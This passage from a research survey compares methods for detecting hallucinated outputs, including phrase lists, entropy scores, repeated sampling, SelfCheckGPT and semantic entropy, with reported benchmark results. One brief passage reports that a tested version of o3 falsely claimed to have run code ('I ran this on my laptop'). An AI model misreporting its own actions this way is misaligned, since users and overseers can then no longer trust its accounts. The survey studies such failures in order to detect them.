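Training a model to stay silent can have the same drawback. A Malaysian version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But when a voice really did speak one of the stock phrases, it transcribed the phrase correctly only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both recordings without speech and synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases. His best version wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. (The 99.9% is so high partly because he had collected many of these recordings precisely because large-v3 wrote words for them.)

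A phrase list also needs to cover what the model invents in the new setting. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) made their own bag from eleven phrases that Whisper often invented for one collection of environmental sounds. On other recordings from that collection, deleting exact matches reduced the share of recordings with invented text from 44.25% to 38.75%. The share fell only from 76.08% to 75.41% on a collection of city sounds, and from 21.35% to 18.11% on a third collection. This was a weak version of the original method, with eleven phrases instead of 294. In one example from the city sounds, Whisper transcribed an idling engine as "so", which was not one of the eleven.

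Removing audio without speech before transcription worked far better, reducing the average across the three collections from 47.2% to 5.2%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's method reduced it to 4.1%. They compared the decoder's internal activity when it invented text with its activity when it correctly wrote nothing, then removed the main differences from its activity on recordings that Whisper had already rated as possibly silent. This raised the word error rate on clear speech from 4.06% to 6.17%. Both methods work by improving the decision about whether anyone spoke, and neither requires knowing which phrases Whisper tends to invent.

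### One translation for many sentences

Translation programs can also write fluent text that has nothing to do with the input. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives an example in which a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks is translated as "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in that style. The paper proposes a test that comes closer to measuring regularity than a phrase list does, because nobody has to know the stock phrases in advance. A program translates a large set of different sentences and flags any translation that appears for more than one of them and is also among the 1% least similar in meaning to their source sentences, according to a separate model.

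They paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German sentences and added these bad pairs to a training set of 160,000 real translations. They then gave the trained model 21 new German sentences. Nine of the translations were invented, and eight of those were exact copies of English sentences from the training data. A model trained without the bad pairs produced no invented translations of the same sentences. In this experiment, the model's default outputs came from repeated errors in the data, not from any genre.

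Correct translations also repeat. The original training data contained 1,900 translations that were each paired with more than one source sentence, as one would expect when "danke" and "vielen Dank" can both become "thank you". Only 41 of them were among the 1% least similar to their sources. If the test had not also compared meaning, it would have flagged many ordinary translations.

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tried the repeated-translation test on cleaner data. They trained a German-to-English model and had professional translators check 3,415 of its translations, most of which they selected because at least one detector had flagged them. The translators found 294 hallucinations. The repeated-translation test flagged 47 translations, of which only 10 were hallucinations, 19 had less serious errors and 18 were correct.

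A related test looks for a phrase that repeats within a single translation. It flagged 32 translations, all of them hallucinations, but missed 54 of the 86 hallucinations of that kind. It probably raised no false alarms because good translations rarely repeat a phrase within one sentence.

Guerreiro and colleagues also checked whether fabricated outputs unrelated to the source were copies of training sentences. Only four of 44 distinct fabrications were exact copies, though others contained long passages that appeared often in the training data. A test that detects only identical outputs will miss text that combines stock passages in new ways. It would also miss two fabricated biographies that differ only in the name and the year of birth.

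Of the detectors that needed no human translation for comparison, the best used the average log probability the model gave to the tokens of its translation. Low confidence was a better sign of invention than repetition was. Later the same year, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measured how much the source sentence contributed to the translation, and doubled the detection accuracy for the most severe hallucinations. As with Whisper, checking whether the output depended on the input worked better than checking whether it was a stock output.

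The repeated-output test is still used for other purposes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) applies it to a system that tries to describe a language model's internal activity in words. If two different inputs produce the same description, ignoring capitalization and spacing, the test flags both. This is a reasonable sign that a description doesn't reflect its input, since different inputs should rarely need identical descriptions.

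### Wrong answers in the right form

Most questions have a right answer that is not empty, and it often has much the same form as a wrong one. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) studies this harder case with 212 questions from nine fields, including programming, finance and medicine. Marín prepared a correct answer to each question from authoritative sources. One person with no expertise in the subjects then answered each question from memory. Marín kept the two answers similar in length so that a detector couldn't use length to tell them apart.

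His method relies on a sentence encoder, a program that converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers. These numbers can be treated as coordinates, so every text becomes a point on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. Training puts texts with related meanings close together. Marín draws an arrow from the question's point to the answer's point and compares its direction with the average for many correct answers:

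Γ = δ · μ

Here δ is the arrow from the question to the answer and μ is the average direction from questions to correct answers, both scaled to length 1. Γ is 1 if δ points in the same direction as μ and 0 if the two are at right angles, and a low score is a reason to suspect the answer is fabricated. In two dimensions, if μ is (1, 0), a δ of (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 and a δ of (0, 1) scores 0.

Γ flags answers that depart from the usual pattern of correct ones, whereas the bag of hallucinations flags outputs that resemble earlier inventions. An invention that closely follows the pattern of correct answers should therefore pass as correct under Γ.

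Marín found roughly this. Detection was 87.8% in fields where answers describe how something in the world works, but only 56.9% in fields where they follow a template. Each test compared a correct and an invented answer to the same question, so guessing would give 50%. These rates overstate how useful the method would be in practice, because a user normally has one answer and no correct one to compare it with.

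His examples show why the fields differ. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the non-expert described it as correcting how proteins fold, which brought in vocabulary from a different part of biology. When asked about GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL, the non-expert wrote that it divides a query between computers, when it combines rows that share a value. The second answer has the expected parts in the expected order (the command, what it does and when to use it), and only the description of what the command does is wrong. Most of what the encoder picks up is therefore the same as in a correct answer.

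Common misconceptions are even harder to detect. The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions, each with a true answer and a false one that many people believe. Marín first tried scoring each answer by its similarity to the question, with lower similarity counting as more suspicious. This gave an AUROC of 0.365, and an entailment model gave 0.311. Both are well below 0.5, the score for guessing, so these detectors tended to rate false answers as less suspicious than true ones. Γ scored 0.535, close to guessing, on questions not used to calculate the average direction.

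Inverting the entailment score would give an AUROC of 0.689, but mostly by exploiting how people wrote the benchmark. Its true answers tend to be long and cautious, while its false answers are short and confident. Marín found that a classifier trained directly on the encoder's numbers reached 0.731, which he attributes to the same difference in style. A detector that learned to distrust short, confident answers would do badly on a question about the capital of Australia, because "Canberra" and "Sydney" have the same form.

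Marín also tested whether good results on a popular benchmark carry over to his questions. For this he used a simpler measure, the share of pairs in which the correct answer was more similar to the question than the invented one. With four different encoders, the results were:

| Source of the false answers | Correct answer more similar to the question |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, written by ChatGPT on request | 88–97% |
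| Marín's questions, written by the non-expert | 69–78% |
| Marín's questions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on request | 73–76% |

He argues that detectors do well on HaluEval because text written to be false carries traces of that instruction, which ordinary errors lack. But in his own tests, Claude also wrote false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as the non-expert's, so it is doubtful that this is the full explanation. The questions in HaluEval, or the length and style of its answers, may matter more. Whatever the reason, a score above 90% on HaluEval is weak evidence of how well the same method will do elsewhere.

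The biggest weakness of the study is that one person wrote all the human fabrications. Someone else might have a different vocabulary, or might be less willing to make up a mechanism for CRISPR. Because the correct answers came from reference sources, a detector could have picked up this person's writing style instead of their errors. Four of the nine fields have fewer than 15 questions each, so comparisons between fields are unreliable. A language model that lacks a fact usually uses the subject's vocabulary much better than a non-expert does, so its fabrications may stay closer to the pattern and be harder to detect.

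Tests on text that Marín did not collect gave mixed results. On answers that specialists had checked, Γ had an AUROC of about 0.70, while the entailment model scored 0.45. On biographies by GPT-3, Γ scored 0.13 lower than the entailment model. Marín attributes this to annotators marking any wrong detail as a serious error, even if it fitted the rest of the biography. A plausible but wrong birthplace is such an error, so Γ is poorly suited to scripted biographies.

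### How predictable was each word?

Other detectors measure how uncertain the model was while writing the answer and ignore the answer's content. They need only one answer, so they take little compute. Villani and colleagues at JPMorganChase proposed one called the Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs the model's next-token probabilities but no access to its internal activity.

The method calculates the token entropy at every position in the answer, then finds the average and the maximum. It compares both with a reference collection of token entropies, ideally from answers known to be true, and combines them:

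score = √(F(average entropy) × F(maximum entropy))

F(x) is the share of tokens in the reference collection with an entropy of x or less. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be false. The maximum matters because a long answer may contain just one uncertain word, which the average would hide.

Suppose the model writes a ten-token sentence about the birth of Inger Falkbjerg, the invented chemist. Nine of the tokens are routine and have an entropy of 0.05 nats each. The city has an entropy of 1.09 nats, based on the probabilities used earlier for her birthplace. The sentence's average entropy is only 0.15, but its maximum is 1.09. If 70% of reference tokens have an entropy of 0.15 or less, and 95% have 1.09 or less, the score is √(0.70 × 0.95), or 0.82.

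Now suppose the model has a stronger default and gives Copenhagen 95% and Aarhus 5%. The entropy at the city falls to 0.20 nats and the average to 0.06. If the corresponding shares of reference tokens are 72% and 55%, the score drops to 0.63. The model has no more information about Falkbjerg than before, but the sentence now looks much more like a true one.

Fluent text that follows a script often has low token entropy because both its wording and its default fillers are predictable. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that when a model assigns a high probability to its hallucination, the pattern of entropies is indistinguishable from that of a true answer. They prove that their detector's errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that true and false answers have different entropy distributions and that the entropies within an answer are independent. It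 therefore doesn't cover a false default to which the model assigns a high probability.

The researchers tested ten models on eight sets of questions. They collected 500 answers for each combination of model and question set, and another language model judged which were false. The distributions for true and false answers differed slightly on average, and in the median test the largest gap between their cumulative curves was 10 percentage points. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. Average entropy alone scored 0.57 to 0.78 and 0.60 to 0.75, respectively, so the detector's additional steps made little difference for these two models.

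Villani and colleagues calculated these scores on the same answers they used to build the reference collection, so the scores may slightly overstate performance. The answers were short and covered factual and arithmetic questions. Tests on biographies or reports would be more informative about scripts, because these texts have many routine words between the invented facts.

Whisper has a built-in filter that discards a transcript if the model both rates speech as unlikely and has low confidence in the words it wrote. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that, with large-v3, transcripts of 86.88% of the non-speech recordings still passed this filter. Whisper often wrote this invented text with high confidence, as one would expect of a stock phrase. Adjusting the encoder's internal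 activity reduced the figure to 27.33%.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in LLaDA, a language model that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. On three sets of factual questions, LLaDA's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.50). On one set, its average confidence was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. Confidence was much more informative in the translation results of Guerreiro and colleagues, so its value depends heavily on the model and the task.

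### When is a stock answer suspicious?

As the previous section noted, regularity is a warning sign only if fabrications are more regular than genuine text. Bayes' rule shows how strong a sign a stock answer is:

odds(invented | stock) = odds(invented) × P(stock | invented) / P(stock | genuine)

Suppose a model invents the birthplace in 30% of its biographies of Danish chemists. If 60% of the invented birthplaces and 60% of the genuine ones are Copenhagen, the fraction on the right is 1, and seeing Copenhagen doesn't help identify an invention. If the model instead writes Copenhagen in 90% of its inventions, the fraction is 1.5, and the chance that a Copenhagen birthplace is invented rises from 30% to 39%. That is hardly enough to justify a warning, especially as the same warning would appear on 60% of the biographies with genuine birthplaces.

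Any other city would be more informative in this example. Other cities together would appear in 10% of invented biographies and 40% of genuine ones, so seeing one would reduce the chance of invention from 30% to about 10%. Human testimony is similar, in that complications are a slightly better sign of truth than common knowledge details are of lying. The advantage disappears if the model spreads its inventions over many fillers, as it tends to do with references.

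Regularity is most useful where genuine text would seldom or never take the same form. If a recording is known to be silent, any words in the transcript are fabricated, so a phrase list is unnecessary. The list is more useful when a program can't determine whether anyone spoke and the phrase would be out of place if they had. For example, Barański and colleagues suggest deleting "subtitles by ..." from transcripts of a doctor speaking.

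The version of o3 that Transluce tested could not run code, so a filter for sentences such as "I ran this on my laptop" could have flagged many of its false reports without flagging any true ones. The released version could run code, and its true reports would contain much of the same wording. To tell them from false ones, a filter would need a record of what the model had run.

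## What does asking the same question many times reveal?

A user can ask a model the same question again even when nobody has a record to check the answer against. If the model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, it will give that answer on almost every run. If it invents a birthday for Inger Falkbjerg, the made-up chemist, it will probably give a different one on the next run. Detectors based on this idea look for answers that change between runs. They need no reference source, and many don't need the model's token probabilities either.

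Differing answers are better evidence that a model is making something up than matching answers are that it knows the fact. If a model gives five different birthdays for one person, at least four are wrong. If it gives the same birthday five times, it may know the date or may be repeating a stable fabrication (discussed in a later section).

### Voting for an answer and checking one

An influential early use of repeated sampling was to improve answers, not to flag false ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each problem 40 times, then took the most common final answer. This method, which they called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They argued that different lines of correct working lead to the same answer,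 while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

A vote returns the most common answer, however few of the answers agree. If 12 of the 40 answers are "18" and no other number appears more than five times, the vote returns 18. A detector uses the same answers to report that only 30% of them agree.

Matching answers are easy to count when the answer is a number, but two biographies of the same person will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues noted that their method could extend to open text if there were a good way to measure whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

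### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tried five such measures in *SelfCheckGPT*. They generated the main answer, which is the text to check, at temperature 0 so that it contained the model's most likely words. They then sampled 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, compared each sentence of the main answer with each sample, and averaged the results. A sentence that the samples fail to support gets a high score.

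For the test, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style articles about 238 people from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 73% of them at least partly wrong. Manakul and colleagues graded the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and the area is the average precision as the detector goes from flagging a few sentences to flagging all the false ones. Random guessing scores 0.73 because 73% of the sentences are false.

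| Measure | What makes a sentence suspicious | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Nothing in the samples closely resembles it | 0.820 | 0.442 |
| Question answering | The samples give different answers to questions about it | 0.843 | 0.481 |
| Word counts | It contains a word that the samples rarely use | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| Entailment | The samples contradict it | 0.925 | 0.661 |
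| Prompting | A language model finds no support for it in the samples | 0.934 | 0.671 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities | GPT-3 gave its words low probabilities on average | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| Guessing | – | 0.730 | 0.270 |

BERTScore measures the similarity of two texts from numerical representations of their words. It did worst of the five, probably because "born in 1951" and "born in 1948" are very similar texts. The entailment and prompting measures test whether the samples support the sentence, and they did better than even the average token probabilities, which users of many commercial models can't see.

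The entailment measure leaves out the "neutral" verdict and divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and entailment. If the classifier gives 0.3 for contradiction, 0.1 for entailment and 0.6 for neutral, the score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, even though the most probable verdict was that the sample had no bearing on the sentence.

These scores overstate how well the method works, because GPT-3 got some of the articles wrong from beginning to end. When the researchers set those articles aside and looked only for seriously wrong sentences in the rest, prompting scored 0.532, compared with 0.297 for guessing. That is still much better, but many of the flags would be false alarms.

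### Three claims about a chemist

Suppose a model writes a biography of Falkbjerg, then writes five more from the same prompt. The table compares three claims from the first biography with the other five biographies. All six biographies are made up for this example.

| Claim in the main answer | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Share that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
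| She took a doctorate in chemistry | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 0/5 |
| She was born on 14 March 1951 | 2 June 1948 | 30 September 1953 | 11 January 1950 | 8 May 1951 | 23 August 1946 | 5/5 |
| She joined Aarhus University in 1983 | 1979 | 1985 | No mention | 1981 | 1986 | 4/5 |

A detector that flags any claim contradicted by more than half of the samples would catch the birthday and the job but miss the doctorate, which is also false because Falkbjerg doesn't exist. Sampling detects variation in the fillers, but the doctorate is effectively part of the script because biographies of chemists nearly always include one.

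Some fillers would also get past the detector. With the probabilities used earlier for her birthplace, Copenhagen appears in 60% of samples at temperature 1. On average, only 40% of samples would contradict "born in Copenhagen", so the detector would usually miss this filler.

Sample 3 raises another difficulty because it doesn't mention the job. Counting contradictions treats that omission as harmless, while counting support treats it as a bad sign and so would also penalise true but minor details that most biographies leave out. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on text from five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using one set of prompts for biographies and another for facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements. Counting support worked better in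 all ten combinations of model and prompt set, which suggests that models leave out invented details more readily than true ones. It also beat the entailment formula from SelfCheckGPT.

Bouchard and colleagues also compared checking whole sentences with checking single claims. They had a language model split each answer into about 25 claims, roughly five per sentence. On biographies, the best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 for claims and 0.65 to 0.72 for sentences. One wrong date makes a whole sentence false even if its other four claims are true, and a single score for the sentence doesn't show which claim is wrong. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) also checks individual facts, using the GPT-3 biographies from the original test.

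Claim scores also predicted a biography's overall accuracy better than comparisons of whole texts did. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores for each biography, the averages had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of claims that were true. Using an entailment model to find contradictions between whole biographies gave correlations of only 0.18 to 0.45. BERTScore on whole biographies reached 0.54 to 0.67 and beat averages of sentence scores, but it doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

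A program can also use claim scores to delete doubtful claims. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were true. After the researchers removed the half with the least support, about 90% of the remaining claims were true, which implies that about 54% of the deleted claims were true as well. The shorter biographies are more accurate but omit many true claims, and Bouchard and colleagues warn that readers may trust the remaining errors more.

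### Does it still work on newer models?

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving every sampling method the same five samples. The table shows the AUROC of the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT and of perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it and needs no extra samples.

| Task | Entailment, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Entailment, Qwen3 8B | Perplexity, Qwen3 8B |
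|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.737 | 0.760 | 0.626 | 0.666 |
| Maths | 0.810 | 0.783 | 0.682 | 0.630 |
| Summarisation | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Science | 0.526 | 0.645 | 0.530 | 0.648 |
| Writing code | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.593 | 0.578 |
| Using tools | 0.665 | 0.832 | 0.616 | 0.786 |

On question answering, perplexity outperformed SelfCheckGPT on all four models in the main comparison and used far less computation. SelfCheckGPT was competitive in maths and summarisation, but barely better than guessing in science. The science questions require applying theorems, and an entailment model may be poor at detecting whether two pieces of mathematical working agree. BERTScore reached 0.739 on the same Llama answers, so the samples contained useful information that the entailment model missed. The best detectors for question answering on Llama 3.1 8B reached about 0.82, but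 they needed access to the model's internal activity and training on labelled answers.

Results were similar for smaller models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.638, and asking the model to judge its own answer did slightly better, at 0.688.

Reasoning models might be expected to disagree with themselves less, because they can consider and reject several answers before giving one. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple choice. They compared agreement with stated confidence, for which the model gives a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. With several samples, they averaged the confidence of those that gave the majority answer. The average AUROCs were:

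| Subject | Stated confidence, one sample | Agreement, eight samples | Stated confidence, eight samples | Both, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. If two samples agree and state confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.8, so the combined score is 0.9. Two samples scored this way beat eight samples scored by either signal alone. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so stated confidence helps rank the many questions on which they agree.

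Agreement beat stated confidence in a few subjects, including law. Bouchard and colleagues also found that the best agreement scores beat stated confidence on long answers, even though two of their models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, reason by default. The type of question may explain part of this difference. Two mistaken samples can easily match on a multiple-choice question because it offers only a few wrong answers, but two invented birthdays will rarely match.

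### References that come back

Academic references suit this method well because a model can invent many different titles. Naser, whose classifier for invented references appeared earlier, also gave each of his ten models the same prompt for references three times. Using bibliographic databases, he confirmed 28.6% of the references that appeared in only one run and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

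Agreement between models was an even stronger sign. The databases confirmed 16.5% of titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave.

Repeating a question helps filter out invented titles. Suppose a filter keeps only titles that appear in at least two of three runs. If a model gives a well-known paper in 70% of runs, the paper's chance of passing is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%. An invented title that the model produces in 10% of runs has about a 3% chance. But a real, obscure paper that it mentions in 20% of runs has only about a 10% chance, so the filter would usually discard it.

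Naser's percentages measure how many of the references that pass the filter are real, not how many real references the filter removes. That loss could be serious for anyone looking for less famous work. The models already favoured famous papers. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields had 50 to 100.

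The filters may also be worse at detecting invention than their results suggest. Naser compared exact titles and estimated that over half of his unconfirmed references were probably real papers with some details wrong. If a model garbles a real title differently each time, the reference will fail both the repetition test and the database check, even though the model didn't invent the paper. The filters therefore partly detect inaccurate copying.

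Agreement between models from the same company isn't fully independent confirmation either. Of all the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano gave, 54% came from both, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. Naser tested small and mid-sized models without web search, so his figures may not hold for the strongest systems or those that look up references.

### How many samples, and at what temperature?

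Manakul and colleagues used 20 samples, but later work suggests that fewer are often enough. Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five samples in the methods for which they varied the number. Del and colleagues, however, saw agreement improve from five samples to eight, by about 0.03 in maths and 0.02 elsewhere. Extra samples give a more precise estimate of how often an answer varies, but they don't help detect a fabrication that the model repeats consistently.

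Temperature can matter more than the number of samples. At temperature 1, the chance that all five biographies of Falkbjerg give Copenhagen as her birthplace is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. At 0.5, that chance rises to 46%. A very high temperature creates the opposite problem, because the model's answers vary even on facts it has learned.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.25 to 2 on questions about images and found that most methods worked best near 1. The answer the user sees can still be generated at a lower temperature, as it was in SelfCheckGPT.

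Results from *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) were less clear. The paper checks whether a model's uncertainty falls at every step of its reasoning. Chains that passed were more accurate than the others by 23.1 percentage points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1. The gap shows no steady trend with temperature, and each figure comes from only 300 cases.

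### Changing the question

Repeating a prompt exactly keeps its wording, which may itself trigger a particular default answer. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative on GPT-3 that takes very little compute. The model answered a question once, then again after an opening such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Both answers used temperature 0, so any change came from the new opening.

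Correct answers stayed the same 83% to 90% of the time, and wrong answers 33% to 48% of the time. Confident and doubtful openings worked about equally well. On one set of questions, the model's original answers were right 34.5% of the time. With the opening "It must be", an original answer had about a 57% chance of being right if it stayed the same and about a 12% chance if it changed. A change was therefore a good reason to doubt the original answer, though answers that stayed the same were still wrong almost half the time.

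A more thorough method, SAC3, rewords the question and also asks other models. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) reports that SAC3 outperformed SelfCheckGPT and can detect errors that repeating the same question misses. But comparisons between the two depend on how much computation each gets. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), SelfCheckGPT had 20 samples, while SAC3 had only two reworded questions because computing resources were limited.

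### What does the checking cost?

Checking each claim in a 25-claim answer against five samples takes six extra generations, five for the samples and one to split the answer into claims. It also takes 125 comparisons by an entailment model, which is much smaller than the model that wrote the text. Bouchard and colleagues also tried turning each claim into a question and asking the model that question repeatedly. With one question per claim and six answers to each, this takes 176 extra generations.

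The method that takes more computation also did worse on biographies, with AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.65. Bouchard and colleagues found that many single claims turn into poor questions. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor might become "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows this can give a different correct answer each time.

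For reasoning models, every extra sample includes another long stretch of working. One way to avoid this is to train the model to judge whether it can solve a problem before it tries. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, did this with Qwen3-4B on maths problems. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising problems the model can and can't solve, and has a maximum of 1. The trained model scored 0.80 while writing about 151 tokens per problem, and agreement among five full answers scored 0.78. But the researchers first had to sample five answers to every training problem to teach the model which ones it could solve.

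## What does semantic entropy add?

Detectors that compare repeated answers can count a change of wording as a change of fact. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, so semantic entropy groups them before measuring how spread out the answers are.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method and illustrated the problem with two imaginary sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

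| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.94 nats | 0.94 nats |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.94 nats | 0.33 nats |

A model that produced the first set would be uncertain which city to name, while one that produced the second would be fairly sure of Paris. Entropy over wordings is the same for both sets. Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer, with a combined probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy of the second set to 0.33 nats.

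### The calculation

A program samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and groups those that imply each other according to an entailment model. The entailment model reads the question along with each answer, because the single word "Paris" asserts nothing and so can't imply anything. The program then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

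where p(c) is the total probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups.

The program compares each new answer with the first member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches, so it doesn't always have to compare every pair of answers. Ten answers take nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ.

Long answers are a problem because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer only 0.35. Farquhar and colleagues, who tested the method on more models in 2024, therefore used the average log probability per token, which gives these two answers the same score. They then rescaled the group totals to add up to 1. They acknowledge that correcting for length has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

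Some companies hide their models' token probabilities. For these models there is a discrete version, in which p(c) is simply the share of the sampled answers that fall in group c. Suppose that ten answers about the birthplace of Inger Falkbjerg, the made-up chemist, give Copenhagen five times, Aarhus three times and Odense twice. Then

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

If all ten samples give Copenhagen, they form one group and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. That is the maximum for ten samples, even for a model that guesses evenly among 365 birthdays and so has an entropy of 5.90 nats. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version worked about as well as the full one.

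High semantic entropy doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. A model that has learned the names of dozens of Danish chemists might name a different one each time someone asks for an example, and be right every time. Statisticians call this variation aleatoric, meaning it comes from the thing being predicted, and call uncertainty due to missing knowledge epistemic. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues that Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy without a proper theoretical grounding, and classifies it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues chose not to separate the two kinds. The distinction matters less in their tests than in ordinary use, because most of their questions have one right answer.

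### Results on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, which consists of quiz questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting the meanings without using their probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the benefit on quiz questions came from grouping answers by meaning. On CoQA, counting reached only 0.66, so the probabilities made more of a difference.

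The 2024 study covered six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used TriviaQA and four other sets of questions: SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school maths). Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, because with the passages the models made too few mistakes to study. Each model wrote ten one-sentence answers at temperature 1 for the entropy calculation and another at 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. GPT-3.5 served as the entailment model. The average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and question set were:

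| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the samples over meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after reading the samples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the samples over wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was also steady, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81 for the different model families and sizes.

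An AUROC of 0.79 still means that the detector wrongly ranks about one in five pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude from their definition of confabulation. They state that semantic entropy "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", and they think such errors have different causes and need other methods. A default filler doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it arises from a lack of knowledge, like the errors they aim to detect, but has zero semantic entropy if the model gives it every time.

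Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors must be the main kind, because embedding regression can also detect other kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. But this may only show that their classifier was weak. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) compared SAPLMA, a better classifier of the same general type, with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also uses ten samples. When SAPLMA had trained on questions from the same set it was tested on, it detected errors better than SINdex in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

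### When do two answers mean the same thing?

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. But if the entailment model wrongly separates one of ten matching answers from the rest, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33 nats, as it would if the language model had really given a different answer once. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proposes a variant with a different entropy formula and acknowledges that the variant has the same problem.

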